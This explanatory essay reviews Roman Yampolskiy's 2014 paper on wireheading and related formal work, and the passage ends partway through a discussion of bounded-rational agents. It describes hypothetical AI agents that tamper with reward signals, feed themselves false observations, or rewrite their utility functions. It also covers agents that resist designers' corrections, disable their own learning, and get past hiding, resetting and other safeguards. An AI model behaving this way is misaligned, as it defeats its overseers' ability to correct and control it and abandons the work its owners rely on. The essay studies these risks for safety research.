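# Roman Yampolskiy on wireheading and the security of an AI's utility function

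## What wireheading is and how the 2014 paper describes it

Wireheading means getting a reward by acting directly on the mechanism that delivers it, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. AI researchers use it for a similar concern about machines. Engineers often use a score to guide a learning program, and a program capable enough to tamper with the source of its score might raise the score without doing the task.

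In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), a survey in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asked whether a machine able to rewrite itself would corrupt the measure of its own success. He concluded that wireheading "remains an unsolved problem" for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many researchers thought that a sufficiently rational machine would not do this. His conclusion was about what researchers had shown by 2013, when he finished the paper, and he did not argue that a solution was impossible.

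### The basic terms

In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in observations and picks actions. Its reward signal is the number it receives as a score for its behaviour. Its utility function is the rule it uses to rank outcomes, or whole histories of actions and observations. Yampolskiy uses "utility function" and "reward function" interchangeably.

A later paper gives a more exact version. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let a utility function assign a number between 0 and 1 to the history at each time step. The value of a whole future is then

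u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later utility compared with immediate utility. With γ at 0.9, a point of utility ten steps away is worth about a third of a point now. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a program by reward, is the special case in which the utility at each step is just the latest reward. Other utility functions can take the agent's own actions into account, so evidence of tampering with the score can count against it.

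Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives the state of the game and a reward. The agent might alter the chess program to report false wins, which corrupts both the observations and the reward signal. It might use a bug in the interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In a variation on their example where a human referee awards the points, the agent might deceive or threaten the referee.

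Yampolskiy discusses all of this as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues, who cite him on the point, reserve the word for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. They class a change to the utility function as self-modification, in which an agent changes its own program. The distinction matters because a proof that the chess agent will leave its utility function alone does not show whether it will leave the chess program alone, as they point out in a footnote about their own theorem.

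Two newer terms, reward hacking and reward tampering, overlap with these. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the task or its score is defined. If the chess agent earned credit for every legal move, it could hack the reward by shuffling its king back and forth, without altering any part of the scoring system. Reward tampering is interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward, so it is wireheading in a trained AI system.

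### The rats and the patients

The original discovery was partly an accident. According to Norgren's *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015), James Olds, a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but put it much too far forward. The rat kept returning to whichever corner of the table it had been in when Olds switched on the current. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then switched to using a box with a lever, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

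Yampolskiy writes that the rats in this research pressed the lever without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. He says they lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and died early. He adds that direct stimulation, unlike drugs, produces no tolerance, and that the appetite for it appears insatiable.

The 1954 experiment supports less than that. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats went into the box on two consecutive days. Each press delivered current during a three-hour period, and the lever did nothing during a half-hour period. Olds and Milner compared the share of time the rats spent pressing in each. They found that stimulation at some sites was a very strong reward, "possibly exceeding" any other that experimenters had used on animals. The sessions were too short to show whether a rat would neglect itself to death, and the box contained no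 grid.

The grid comes from work that Olds (1958) reviewed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to get three more at another. Experimenters raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. In some cases the drive looked at least twice as strong as hunger, though it had a limit.

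The phrase "without rest" also needs correcting. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept, and went back to the lever when it woke. Whether a rat became satiated depended on where its electrode was. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept pressing for as long as they physically could, but Olds reported "genuine satiation" at sites in the forebrain. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, the forebrain region named in the 1954 paper's title, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

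The claim about tolerance is the best supported. Olds found stable rates over months of daily testing, and *Encore* (2022), a review of animal models of depression, lists the absence of tolerance among the method's advantages. On the claim about fatal neglect, *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) studied rats deprived of food. Experiments have shown that rats starve themselves when food and stimulation are available together for only a limited time each day, but this does not describe what the rats of 1954 did.

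Yampolskiy also cites "successful wireheading experiments on humans" by the psychiatrist Robert Heath. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two patients and reported that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Patient B-19, who appears in many retellings, came later. The BBC's *The science of addiction* dates his experiment to 1970 and reports that he made over 1,000 presses a session.

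Heath's remark about pleasure fits later neuroscience better than it fits the belief Yampolskiy reports, that direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguished "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer wanted to eat, but their facial reactions to sweetness stayed normal. Stimulation through an electrode produced intense wanting to eat without increasing liking, as Berridge (2018) describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may therefore want the stimulation without feeling intense pleasure from it.

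That correction helps the analogy with machines. Yampolskiy knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure, so the analogy would fail if wireheading required it. A signal shapes the behaviour of both the rat and a reinforcement learner, and in both cases the signal can occur without the things it normally tracks, such as food for the rat or a finished task for the machine.

The analogy fails on the question that matters most for the 2014 paper, which is how a machine would choose if it understood its own design and could foresee the results of tampering with it. The rat experiments provide no evidence about this because the rats never considered whether to become wireheads. An experimenter implanted the electrode, and the rat learned what the lever did by pressing it. A rat's body also imposes limits that a machine may not have. The rat tires and sleeps, and it dies if it neglects itself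 for long enough.

### Counterfeit utility, in society and in Eurisko

Yampolskiy's clearest human example of wireheading is drug use, and he counts caffeine and painkillers along with heroin. Drawing on an earlier paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he then broadens the definition to include any case where someone gets a high score without achieving the outcome the score should measure. He calls this counterfeit utility. For example, money measures the value of goods and services, but a forger prints it without producing either. Students who want grades more than learning copy assignments or break into school computers. Companies pay for favourable reviews instead of improving the product. He also includes contraception, because it separates sexual pleasure from the reproduction it evolved to promote.

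A drug user acts on his own reward system, but a forger corrupts a measure that belongs to other people and defrauds whoever relies on it. The forger's own preferences don't change. He wants things that money buys, and he can buy them with forged notes. A machine could defraud its owners in the same way without being confused about its own goals, so an argument that rational agents protect their own goals gives the owners no reason to think it won't. In the school example, which Yampolskiy takes from the book *Freakonomics*, teachers were supposed to guard the measure, but they began to help with the cheating once schools tied their pay to test results.

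Examples of wireheading in machines were scarce when Yampolskiy wrote. Both of his come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields by revising its own heuristics (rules of thumb) and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. In one episode, Eurisko had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. Discoveries are hard to make and carry a risk of error. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko could get a top score under the new rules by doing nothing, which it did for the rest of the night.

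In the other failure, Eurisko's standard of success stayed the same, but its records became false. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result, so it kept lists of which rules had proposed what. Then a rule arose that only searched for highly rated items and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It soon had a very high rating because it seemed to have contributed to everything that went well. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the failure that left Eurisko idle for a night changed the utility function, while this rule gave false evidence to a utility function that still worked.

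Eurisko generated changes to itself and kept those that scored well, and it could change its scoring in the same way, so neither failure required any insight. Lenat dealt with the problem by preventing the program from modifying its scoring code. Yampolskiy calls the two cases "mostly interesting as proofs of concept", which seems right. They show that a self-modifying program can wirehead, but Eurisko could not predict the results of its changes, so they are weak evidence about a machine that could predict them.

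### Eight scenarios for more capable machines

Yampolskiy then lists eight ways a capable machine might wirehead. He does not sort them, but most can be grouped by what the machine corrupts.

Half of them concern the reward signal. In the simplest, a system with a built-in reward button learns to imitate the effect of someone pressing it. Two more describe what might follow. A machine trying to get the largest possible reward might turn all available matter into memory to store an ever larger number, or it might kill people because they could interfere with its supply of reward. In the fourth, the machine finds a simple action that gives an immediate reward and repeats it forever, as automated scripts do when they collect points in online games. That last case involves no corruption, and most researchers would now call it reward hacking.

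An agent can also tamper with its observations. In a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, an agent has access to a delusion box, a device that lets it alter what it observes. It could use the box to surround itself with a virtual world in which its task is already done. Its utility function would then return a high value based on false observations, even though the agent had done nothing for its owner. Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of agent would use the box, and a reinforcement learner would, because its reward is one of the things it observes. Yampolskiy compares the device to films and video games, and warns against confusing it with "AI boxing", which means confining a dangerous system so that it cannot reach the outside world.

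Three scenarios concern the utility function. A machine might swap a hard goal for an easy one, such as a state of the world that would come about anyway. It might revise its ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world, so that part of its old goal no longer refers to anything. Or it might inflate its rewards, giving itself a million points for an action that used to earn one. Inflation does damage when some rewards grow and others do not, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number would leave the ranking of actions unchanged. Yampolskiy notes that relative values would shift and make behaviour unpredictable, and he expects such a program to end up spending all its time adjusting the weights.

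In the remaining scenario, the machine alters people. If it earns points for human happiness, it may find it easier to change people than to make the world suit them. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a short story from the journal *Nature* in which a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) decides that the human brain cannot sustain constant pleasure. It tells its listeners that they need to be redesigned and that it has the design ready.

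Yampolskiy attaches no probabilities to any of these, and some of his sources are weak. He cites a mailing-list message for the reward loop and a discussion under a blog post for reward inflation. The list covers what a designer would have to rule out, but it gives no reason to expect any particular item.

### Perverse instantiation

A machine with a badly worded goal could do serious harm even if it never tampered with its reward. Yampolskiy treats this as a second problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where a machine fulfils the letter of an instruction in a way its author would reject. Yampolskiy's example is the order to "make all people happy". A machine could comply by lobotomising everyone, surgically fixing smiles on their faces, or giving them a daily cocktail of drugs. It could also kill everyone, since there would then be no unhappy people.

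One response is to word the order more carefully. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, a website whose contributors tried to write wishes that no genie could twist. The wish sets a healing rate, limits any disability to ten days in a row, provides a spoken formula for growing younger and another for dying, and defines "year" and "day" by an international standard. The site also has a long list of corrections to the wish.

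Yampolskiy himself proposes a language free of ambiguity. He suggests starting with Loglan and Lojban, artificial languages based on logic. The new language would also need to be able to specify states of the universe, perhaps down to individual subatomic particles.

He then gives most of the reasons this would not be enough. Exact wording helps only with a machine that follows its orders literally. A benevolent machine with common sense would not need it, and a hostile one could search all the plans that satisfy the wording and carry out the worst. A superintelligence might also find a loophole no human could have understood in advance. Yampolskiy adds that as a wish becomes more formal, the chances of a critical error "increase exponentially", but he does not show why. A simple model gives a similar result. If each clause of a wish has an independent 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake,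 the chance that the whole wish is sound shrinks exponentially with its length, and a wish of 100 clauses has a 63% chance of at least one such mistake.

The order in Yampolskiy's own example fails because it leaves out nearly everything its author cares about, not because it is ambiguous. A more precise language would not supply what is missing. In standard logic, "all people are happy" is true when there are no people, so in a language built on logic, killing everyone would satisfy the order. Yampolskiy does not raise this difficulty, but he comes near it when he writes that without access to human common sense "there is little we can do" about such outcomes. He leaves open whether all humans share one common sense or whether it varies between cultures and periods.

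## The view that rational agents will refuse to wirehead

Yampolskiy describes a consensus among researchers that a machine able to predict the results of changing itself will choose not to wirehead. He quotes several of them, and nearly all rely on the same argument. An agent considering a change to its goals judges it by the goals it already has, so it rejects a change that would make it stop pursuing them.

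### Judging a change by present goals

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the argument in 2011 with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want to kill people and knows the pill would make him more likely to do it, so he refuses, even though he would be glad afterward if he took it. Yudkowsky thought this supported a "folk theorem" (a result that a field accepts without a formal proof) that under ordinary circumstances rational agents change themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences about outcomes.

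Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied the same reasoning to a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could wirehead by raising the count without playing. Before doing so, it uses its model of the world to predict how a version of itself that did this would behave. That version would spend its time raising the count and win no more games. The machine's utility depends on games won, not on the count, so the plan scores badly, and Omohundro expected the machine to work hard to prevent wireheading.

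He added a condition in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If the designers had defined utility as making the count as big as possible, the machine would have every reason to raise the count directly. A more intelligent machine would do the same, because it would still pursue the goal its designers had written down.

The argument also assumes that an advanced AI will have a definite utility function to protect. Omohundro thought it would, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. A system that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using energy without becoming better off by its own standards. He expected a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws. He also doubted that designers could stop it from changing itself by blocking access to its code, since it would treat the barrier as a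 problem to solve. If he was right, an AI that does not want to corrupt its goals is safer than one that is only blocked from doing so.

Daniel Dewey extended the argument in 2011 to an "observation-utility maximizer", an agent whose utility function scores its history of interaction with the world. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey argues that the agent will not change its utility function, because the change is unlikely to score well on the present one, and will not falsify its memories, for a similar reason. Sensor tampering is harder to rule out, because a false reading might look like success. Dewey answers that the history will contain evidence of the tampering, so a properly designed utility function will treat the later readings as unreliable. This argument depends on the designer building in that distrust.

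Hibbard (2012) reports in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Dewey argued reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieved what their designers wanted. He proposed instead a value learner, which starts with many possible utility functions and uses evidence to decide how much weight to give each. The post *Value learners & wireheading* argues that this design rules out wireheading in the traditional sense, because the agent's definition fixes in advance which actions and observations can change the weights. Yampolskiy objects that such an agent might still learn to value the wrong thing.

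### Agents that falsify their observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined the sensor problem by giving four kinds of agent a delusion box. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment by considering every program that could have produced its observations. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. Ring and Orseau argue for their results but do not fully prove them.

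For the reinforcement learner the argument is short. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, because the box can supply a constant reward of 1 if it exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without one. The first quantity is larger once

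P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to get there sooner, so it programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores points for predicting what it will observe next, uses the box to feed itself an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid constant use, because it can learn little about the world from data it has written itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard replies that its utility function is very specialised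 and that designers will want machines that pursue many other goals.

Yampolskiy's summary of these results needs two corrections. He writes that the reinforcement learner will use the delusion box "to modify its code", but the box changes the agent's observations, and in this part of the paper the agent cannot modify its code. He also omits that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box, which makes the problem look specific to reinforcement learning. The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, but it still deludes itself because its utility function depends only on its observations.

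This does not refute the argument about Gandhi, because the goal-seeking agent keeps its original utility function and satisfies it with false observations. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function, has the same weakness. Yampolskiy quotes Schmidhuber's work in support of the consensus, but Ring and Orseau note that the design would not prevent an agent from using the box.

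They then consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward, so the remaining threat to that reward is a change to the code that maintains it. In a simplified case, the agent's best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is survival. A machine can therefore protect its code without doing anything its owners want.

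### Defining utility over a model of the world

Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to close the gap. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

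One of his two worked examples amounts to a guessing game. The environment contains a switch that resets to on or off at random every fourth step. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position and 0 otherwise. It can watch the switch or replace what it sees with values of its choice. If it watches, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it falsifies its observations, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5. The score depends on the switch in the agent's model, and the agent has learned that its false readings carry no information about that switch.

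The agent in this example rejects the delusion box because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose this reason to avoid corrupting its sensors. It would also gain nothing from deluding itself, since false readings would not raise its utility.

Telling the agent what to value is harder, because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must therefore start as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that algorithms can do the matching, and he acknowledges that two examples prove nothing about a broad class of agents.

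Hibbard explains his own refusal to take methamphetamine in the same way in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). His model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. He accepts that the design needs an accurate model, but thinks an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

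A machine with an accurate model could still change the people whose values it is supposed to serve. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) treats this as a separate problem and proposes that the machine judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time.

### Three agents and three theorems

Hibbard also proved that an agent will not rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and its environment cannot read or alter its program. Everitt and colleagues wanted a stronger result because Hibbard had shown that an agent can behave optimally without modifying itself, but had not ruled out equally good plans that include harmful modifications. In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose any utility function for the next step. Its utility function does not penalize these changes.

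They define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour.

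Some simple numbers show how they differ in the case of the chess agent, which can rewrite its utility function to return 1 for everything. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that a constant utility of x per step is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, in total. Suppose that honest play earns 0.5 a step, worth 5. After the rewrite the agent has no reason to win, so suppose that it plays badly and earns 0.1 a step by the old function, worth 1. By the new function it earns 1 a step, worth 10. Counting from the first step after the change, the three agents face these choices:

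| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent's choice illustrates Theorem 14, in which Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the function that returns 1 is optimal for such an agent, because it achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

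Theorem 15 shows that self-modification does not change the value the ignorant agent calculates. The agent values both options at 5 because it expects to keep playing good chess after the rewrite. It therefore has no motive to damage itself but may do so by accident. Similarly, a robot that did not understand that its circuits control its behaviour might not object to breaking them.

Theorem 16 is the formal version of the Gandhi argument. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so the new policy would have a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent would not have chosen it. The agent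 may still change itself in harmless ways, such as to run faster.

The theorem is less reassuring than it appears. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they define both the agent's aim and its performance by the same original utility function. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows which of its actions will modify it. Yampolskiy's objection starts from the point that a real machine would do neither.

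The theorem also doesn't protect the chess program, even from a perfect realistic agent. If the agent could make the program report a win at every step, its original utility function would give it 1 per step, for a value of 10, compared with 5 for honest play. The realistic agent would therefore corrupt the chess program for the same reason that it refuses to rewrite its utility function. To prevent this, designers would need something like Hibbard's approach as well as the theorem.

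A realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers gave it the wrong goal and later tried to fix it, the agent would refuse the repair for the same reason Gandhi refused the pill. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn that a realistic agent might also disable its own learning. If its utility function was supposed to change as it learned more about what people wanted, the agent could do better by its present function by stopping that process. It might also stop exploring if exploration lowered its expected utility. Because goal preservation makes mistakes harder to repair, designers have a reason to get the goal right before they switch the machine on.

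### Changing goals to get a better deal

An agent that judges changes by its present goals will still accept some drastic ones. In the thought experiment described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility agrees to make itself unable to choose any further actions in exchange for a larger reward than it could earn in any other way.

Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have a utility function that refers to its own contents, so that the agent must change the function to satisfy it. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to make them less likely to attack.

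Yampolskiy later helped to develop the third exception. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a machine may change its goals to influence other agents. They set three conditions: the machine must expect to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. A machine much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make such a change.

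In their simplest case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly changes its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make the same change, neither gets anything. A machine could also deter blackmailers by making itself hate giving in to them, or give its promises credibility by making itself hate breaking them.

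Keeping its old goals and acting as if it had the new ones would work only if the machine's pretence were convincing, and Miller and colleagues are concerned with cases where others can inspect the utility function or infer it from behaviour. These cases do not contradict Theorem 16, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes. In a negotiation, such changes do affect what the agent observes, because the other side responds to them.

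A series of such bargains can take a machine far from its original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a machine that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and each agrees to value both equally. A powerful third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine now opposes the paperclips it originally wanted, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this if, at the first bargain, it had added a rule to its utility function against any later change that was worse by its original goal.

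Miller and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, do not count ordinary wireheading among these exceptions. They call it "a real concern", but they accept that an agent uses its old goal to judge a new one. If a machine manipulates the counter meant to measure its progress, they think its goal was always to maximise the number in the counter and its designers were mistaken about that goal. Omohundro had said the same about a chess machine built to maximise its count of wins.

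## Yampolskiy's case that the problem remains unsolved

Even if a rational machine would refuse to corrupt its own goals, someone else might corrupt them. Yampolskiy gives the example of a military robot that an enemy could hack, infect with a virus, or capture and rewire, and then turn against its builders. He compares this to the brainwashing of prisoners of war. A robot that values its present goals has a reason to resist such changes but may be unable to prevent them.

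Yampolskiy therefore treats the utility function as something to secure. Security engineers expect some attacks to get through, so they try to detect attacks as well as prevent them. He wants to do the same for changes to a utility function, whether an outsider forces them or the agent makes them itself. He suggests behavioural profiling, which means recording how an agent normally acts and looking for departures from that pattern. He had already worked on recognising bots in online games and detecting cheats at online poker. He gives the idea only a sentence, and it would be hard to apply to the machines that worry him most. A self-improving machine often changes its behaviour for good reasons, and one that knew it was being monitored could act normally after its goals had changed.

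### Six protective measures

Yampolskiy reviews nine proposed solutions to wireheading. Three of them are learning the utility function from evidence, tying it to a model of the world, and relying on a rational agent to refuse. The other six are safeguards that designers or circumstances would impose:

| Measure | How it would work | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible reward function | Designers hide, encrypt or hardwire the function | It should work below human level, but a superintelligence would probably break the protection, use a third party or influence its designers. Lack of access may also limit the agent's abilities |
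| Resetting | The agent may edit the function, but the original returns after a set time or number of steps | The agent can make one temporary edit after another |
| Revulsion | Designers give the agent an aversion to changing the function | Much the same as for an inaccessible function |
| Utility indifference | Designers adjust the function so that the agent neither gains nor loses from a change to its goals | The agent could get around this indirectly or through other agents |
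| External controls | Laws, surveillance or other machines keep the agent from wireheading | Rules are unlikely to work well on machines, though a network of machines might police its members |
| Competition between agents | Agents that wirehead stagnate and lose out to the rest | A superintelligence would probably have no rivals |

Lenat's repair of Eurisko is an example of an inaccessible reward function, and Yampolskiy sees something similar in nature. People and animals have had no direct access to their DNA or neurons throughout their evolution, and some "ultra-conserved" parts of the human genome seem protected from evolutionary change. People can still choose new goals at the level of ideas, which he thinks may explain why they adapt so well to new environments.

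Yampolskiy's objection to barriers is convincing if the machine wants to get past them. It is weaker against revulsion and indifference, which are meant to remove that motive. A machine averse to editing its utility function has no reason to look for a way to do it. However, designers would have to define the aversion broadly enough, because a machine averse only to editing the function might still feed it false observations.

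Utility indifference, which the philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, also has a drawback that Yampolskiy does not mention. An agent that does not care whether its goals change would let its designers correct a mistake in them, but it also has no reason to stop an enemy from changing them.

### Rare errors and many decisions

Yampolskiy's main argument against the refusal view is that real agents make mistakes. No agent could compute the whole future of a chaotic universe, so perfect rationality is impossible, and an agent can at best predict outcomes with high probability. He imagines a machine that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which would be far better than any human. It would still get one decision in a hundred wrong. Since a superintelligence would make trillions of decisions a second, Yampolskiy concludes that it would "go astray as soon as it is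 turned on".

The chance of making no errors in n decisions is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% after 100 decisions and about 0.004% after 1,000.

This arithmetic assumes that the machine keeps deciding whether to modify itself. Most of its trillions of decisions would be about other things. If it considered changing its utility function once a year, it would have a 37% chance of going a century without an error.

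The argument also assumes that every error does harm, but some errors would mean rejecting a useful change, and others would only make the program slower. A cautious machine could test changes on a copy of itself and reject any that were not clearly good.

Finally, the calculation treats errors as independent and equally likely at each decision. If they came from a shared blind spot, they would cluster, and the machine would be more likely to make none. The machine might also get better at judging changes as it improves itself. If its error rate started at 1% and halved with each decision, its chance of ever making an error would stay below 2%.

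Even so, the danger is real, because a single error might be enough. An agent can usually correct an ordinary mistake later, but if it adopts the wrong goal by mistake, it will judge all later changes by that goal. The reasoning meant to protect its original goal will then protect the wrong one. Resetting, which Yampolskiy rejects, might help if the altered agent could not disable it.

### The unknown pill

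Gandhi knows what the pill does in Yudkowsky's story, but Yampolskiy replies that an agent who finds a pill in real life would not know this. The agent can analyse the ingredients and try to predict their effect on its body, but Yampolskiy considers a perfect analysis "next to impossible".

The agent must also decide how far ahead to look, since a change that helps over ten steps may be harmful over a thousand. Yampolskiy notes that people discount the future hyperbolically, so their preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. A fixed discount factor avoids such reversals, but the agent still has to predict the long-term effects of a change.

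Gandhi could refuse every pill he did not understand. A machine that did the same would be safe from this problem, but it would give up most of its chances to improve itself. The argument therefore applies mainly to machines that accept changes they only partly understand because the expected gains are large. It also applies when an agent does not recognise that something is changing its values. Yampolskiy observes that most people would object if someone altered their values directly, but usually do not mind if advertising or state education does it gradually.

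Hibbard's point about the pistol and the hair dryer, made in April 2013, the month Yampolskiy submitted his paper, is a reason to worry less about this. If inaccurate models cause simpler failures first, designers should see plenty of ordinary accidents before they see a corrupted utility function. This is a good answer if the agent's model is poor in general, but it is less reassuring if the agent understands pistols well and misunderstands only its own program. A machine can learn about pistols from many examples, but it has never seen each new version of itself in operation.

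### Goal fulfilment, and people who wirehead

Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design might conclude that its real aim is to fulfil goals, whatever they are. It could then choose easy goals with high rewards and enter "wirehead heaven".

The argument works only for an agent that already values fulfilling whatever goals it has, like the hedonistic agent in the 2016 theorems. Self-understanding alone is not enough. A chess machine may understand that it would have played draughts if its programmers had written a different utility function, but that gives it no reason to take up draughts. Yampolskiy offers the argument only as a possibility, and he does not explain why an agent with some other goal would come to think this way.

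He then asks why some people wirehead if rational agents refuse to. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so for someone without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as anything else. He thinks wireheading is less likely among people with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi or Mother Teresa, and more likely among teenagers and people who have achieved a great ambition or lost a child.

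His evidence for this is weak. He cites *Intelligence and Substance Use*, a 2010 paper by Kanazawa and Hellberg, for the finding that smarter people are more likely to experiment with drugs. He reasons that a more intelligent agent without a set goal will explore more. But the finding does not show that the people who tried drugs lacked goals, and trying a drug is not the same as giving up everything else for it. He gives no data for his other examples. His explanation also does not account for the many addicts who have strong goals and badly want to stop.

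If the explanation is right, it supports the opposing view. Yampolskiy writes that a person with an unshakeable goal is "essentially wirehead proof", and a machine with an explicit utility function would have such a goal. The comparison with people is more worrying for a machine whose goals emerge from training and are not explicitly written down.

### Wrong beliefs and imperfect choices

Whether small errors add up depends on the kind of error. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) added small imperfections to the agent in the 2016 model of self-modification. They calculated how much of the value remaining at a given step the agent could lose in the worst case.

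Suppose that the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next can be wrong by up to ε, but that it always makes the best choice given those beliefs. Its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, this is about 20 − 18.35, or 1.65 out of a possible 10. The limit is the same at every step, so the loss does not grow. An agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 loses even less, at most 0.2. These agents may modify themselves, but they never do so in a way that looks worse by their nearly correct standards.

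Now suppose that the agent's beliefs are correct but its choices are imperfect, so that its plan can fall short of the best one by up to ε, measured from the start. Its worst-case loss at step t is

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, the loss could be 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and all 10 by step 67.

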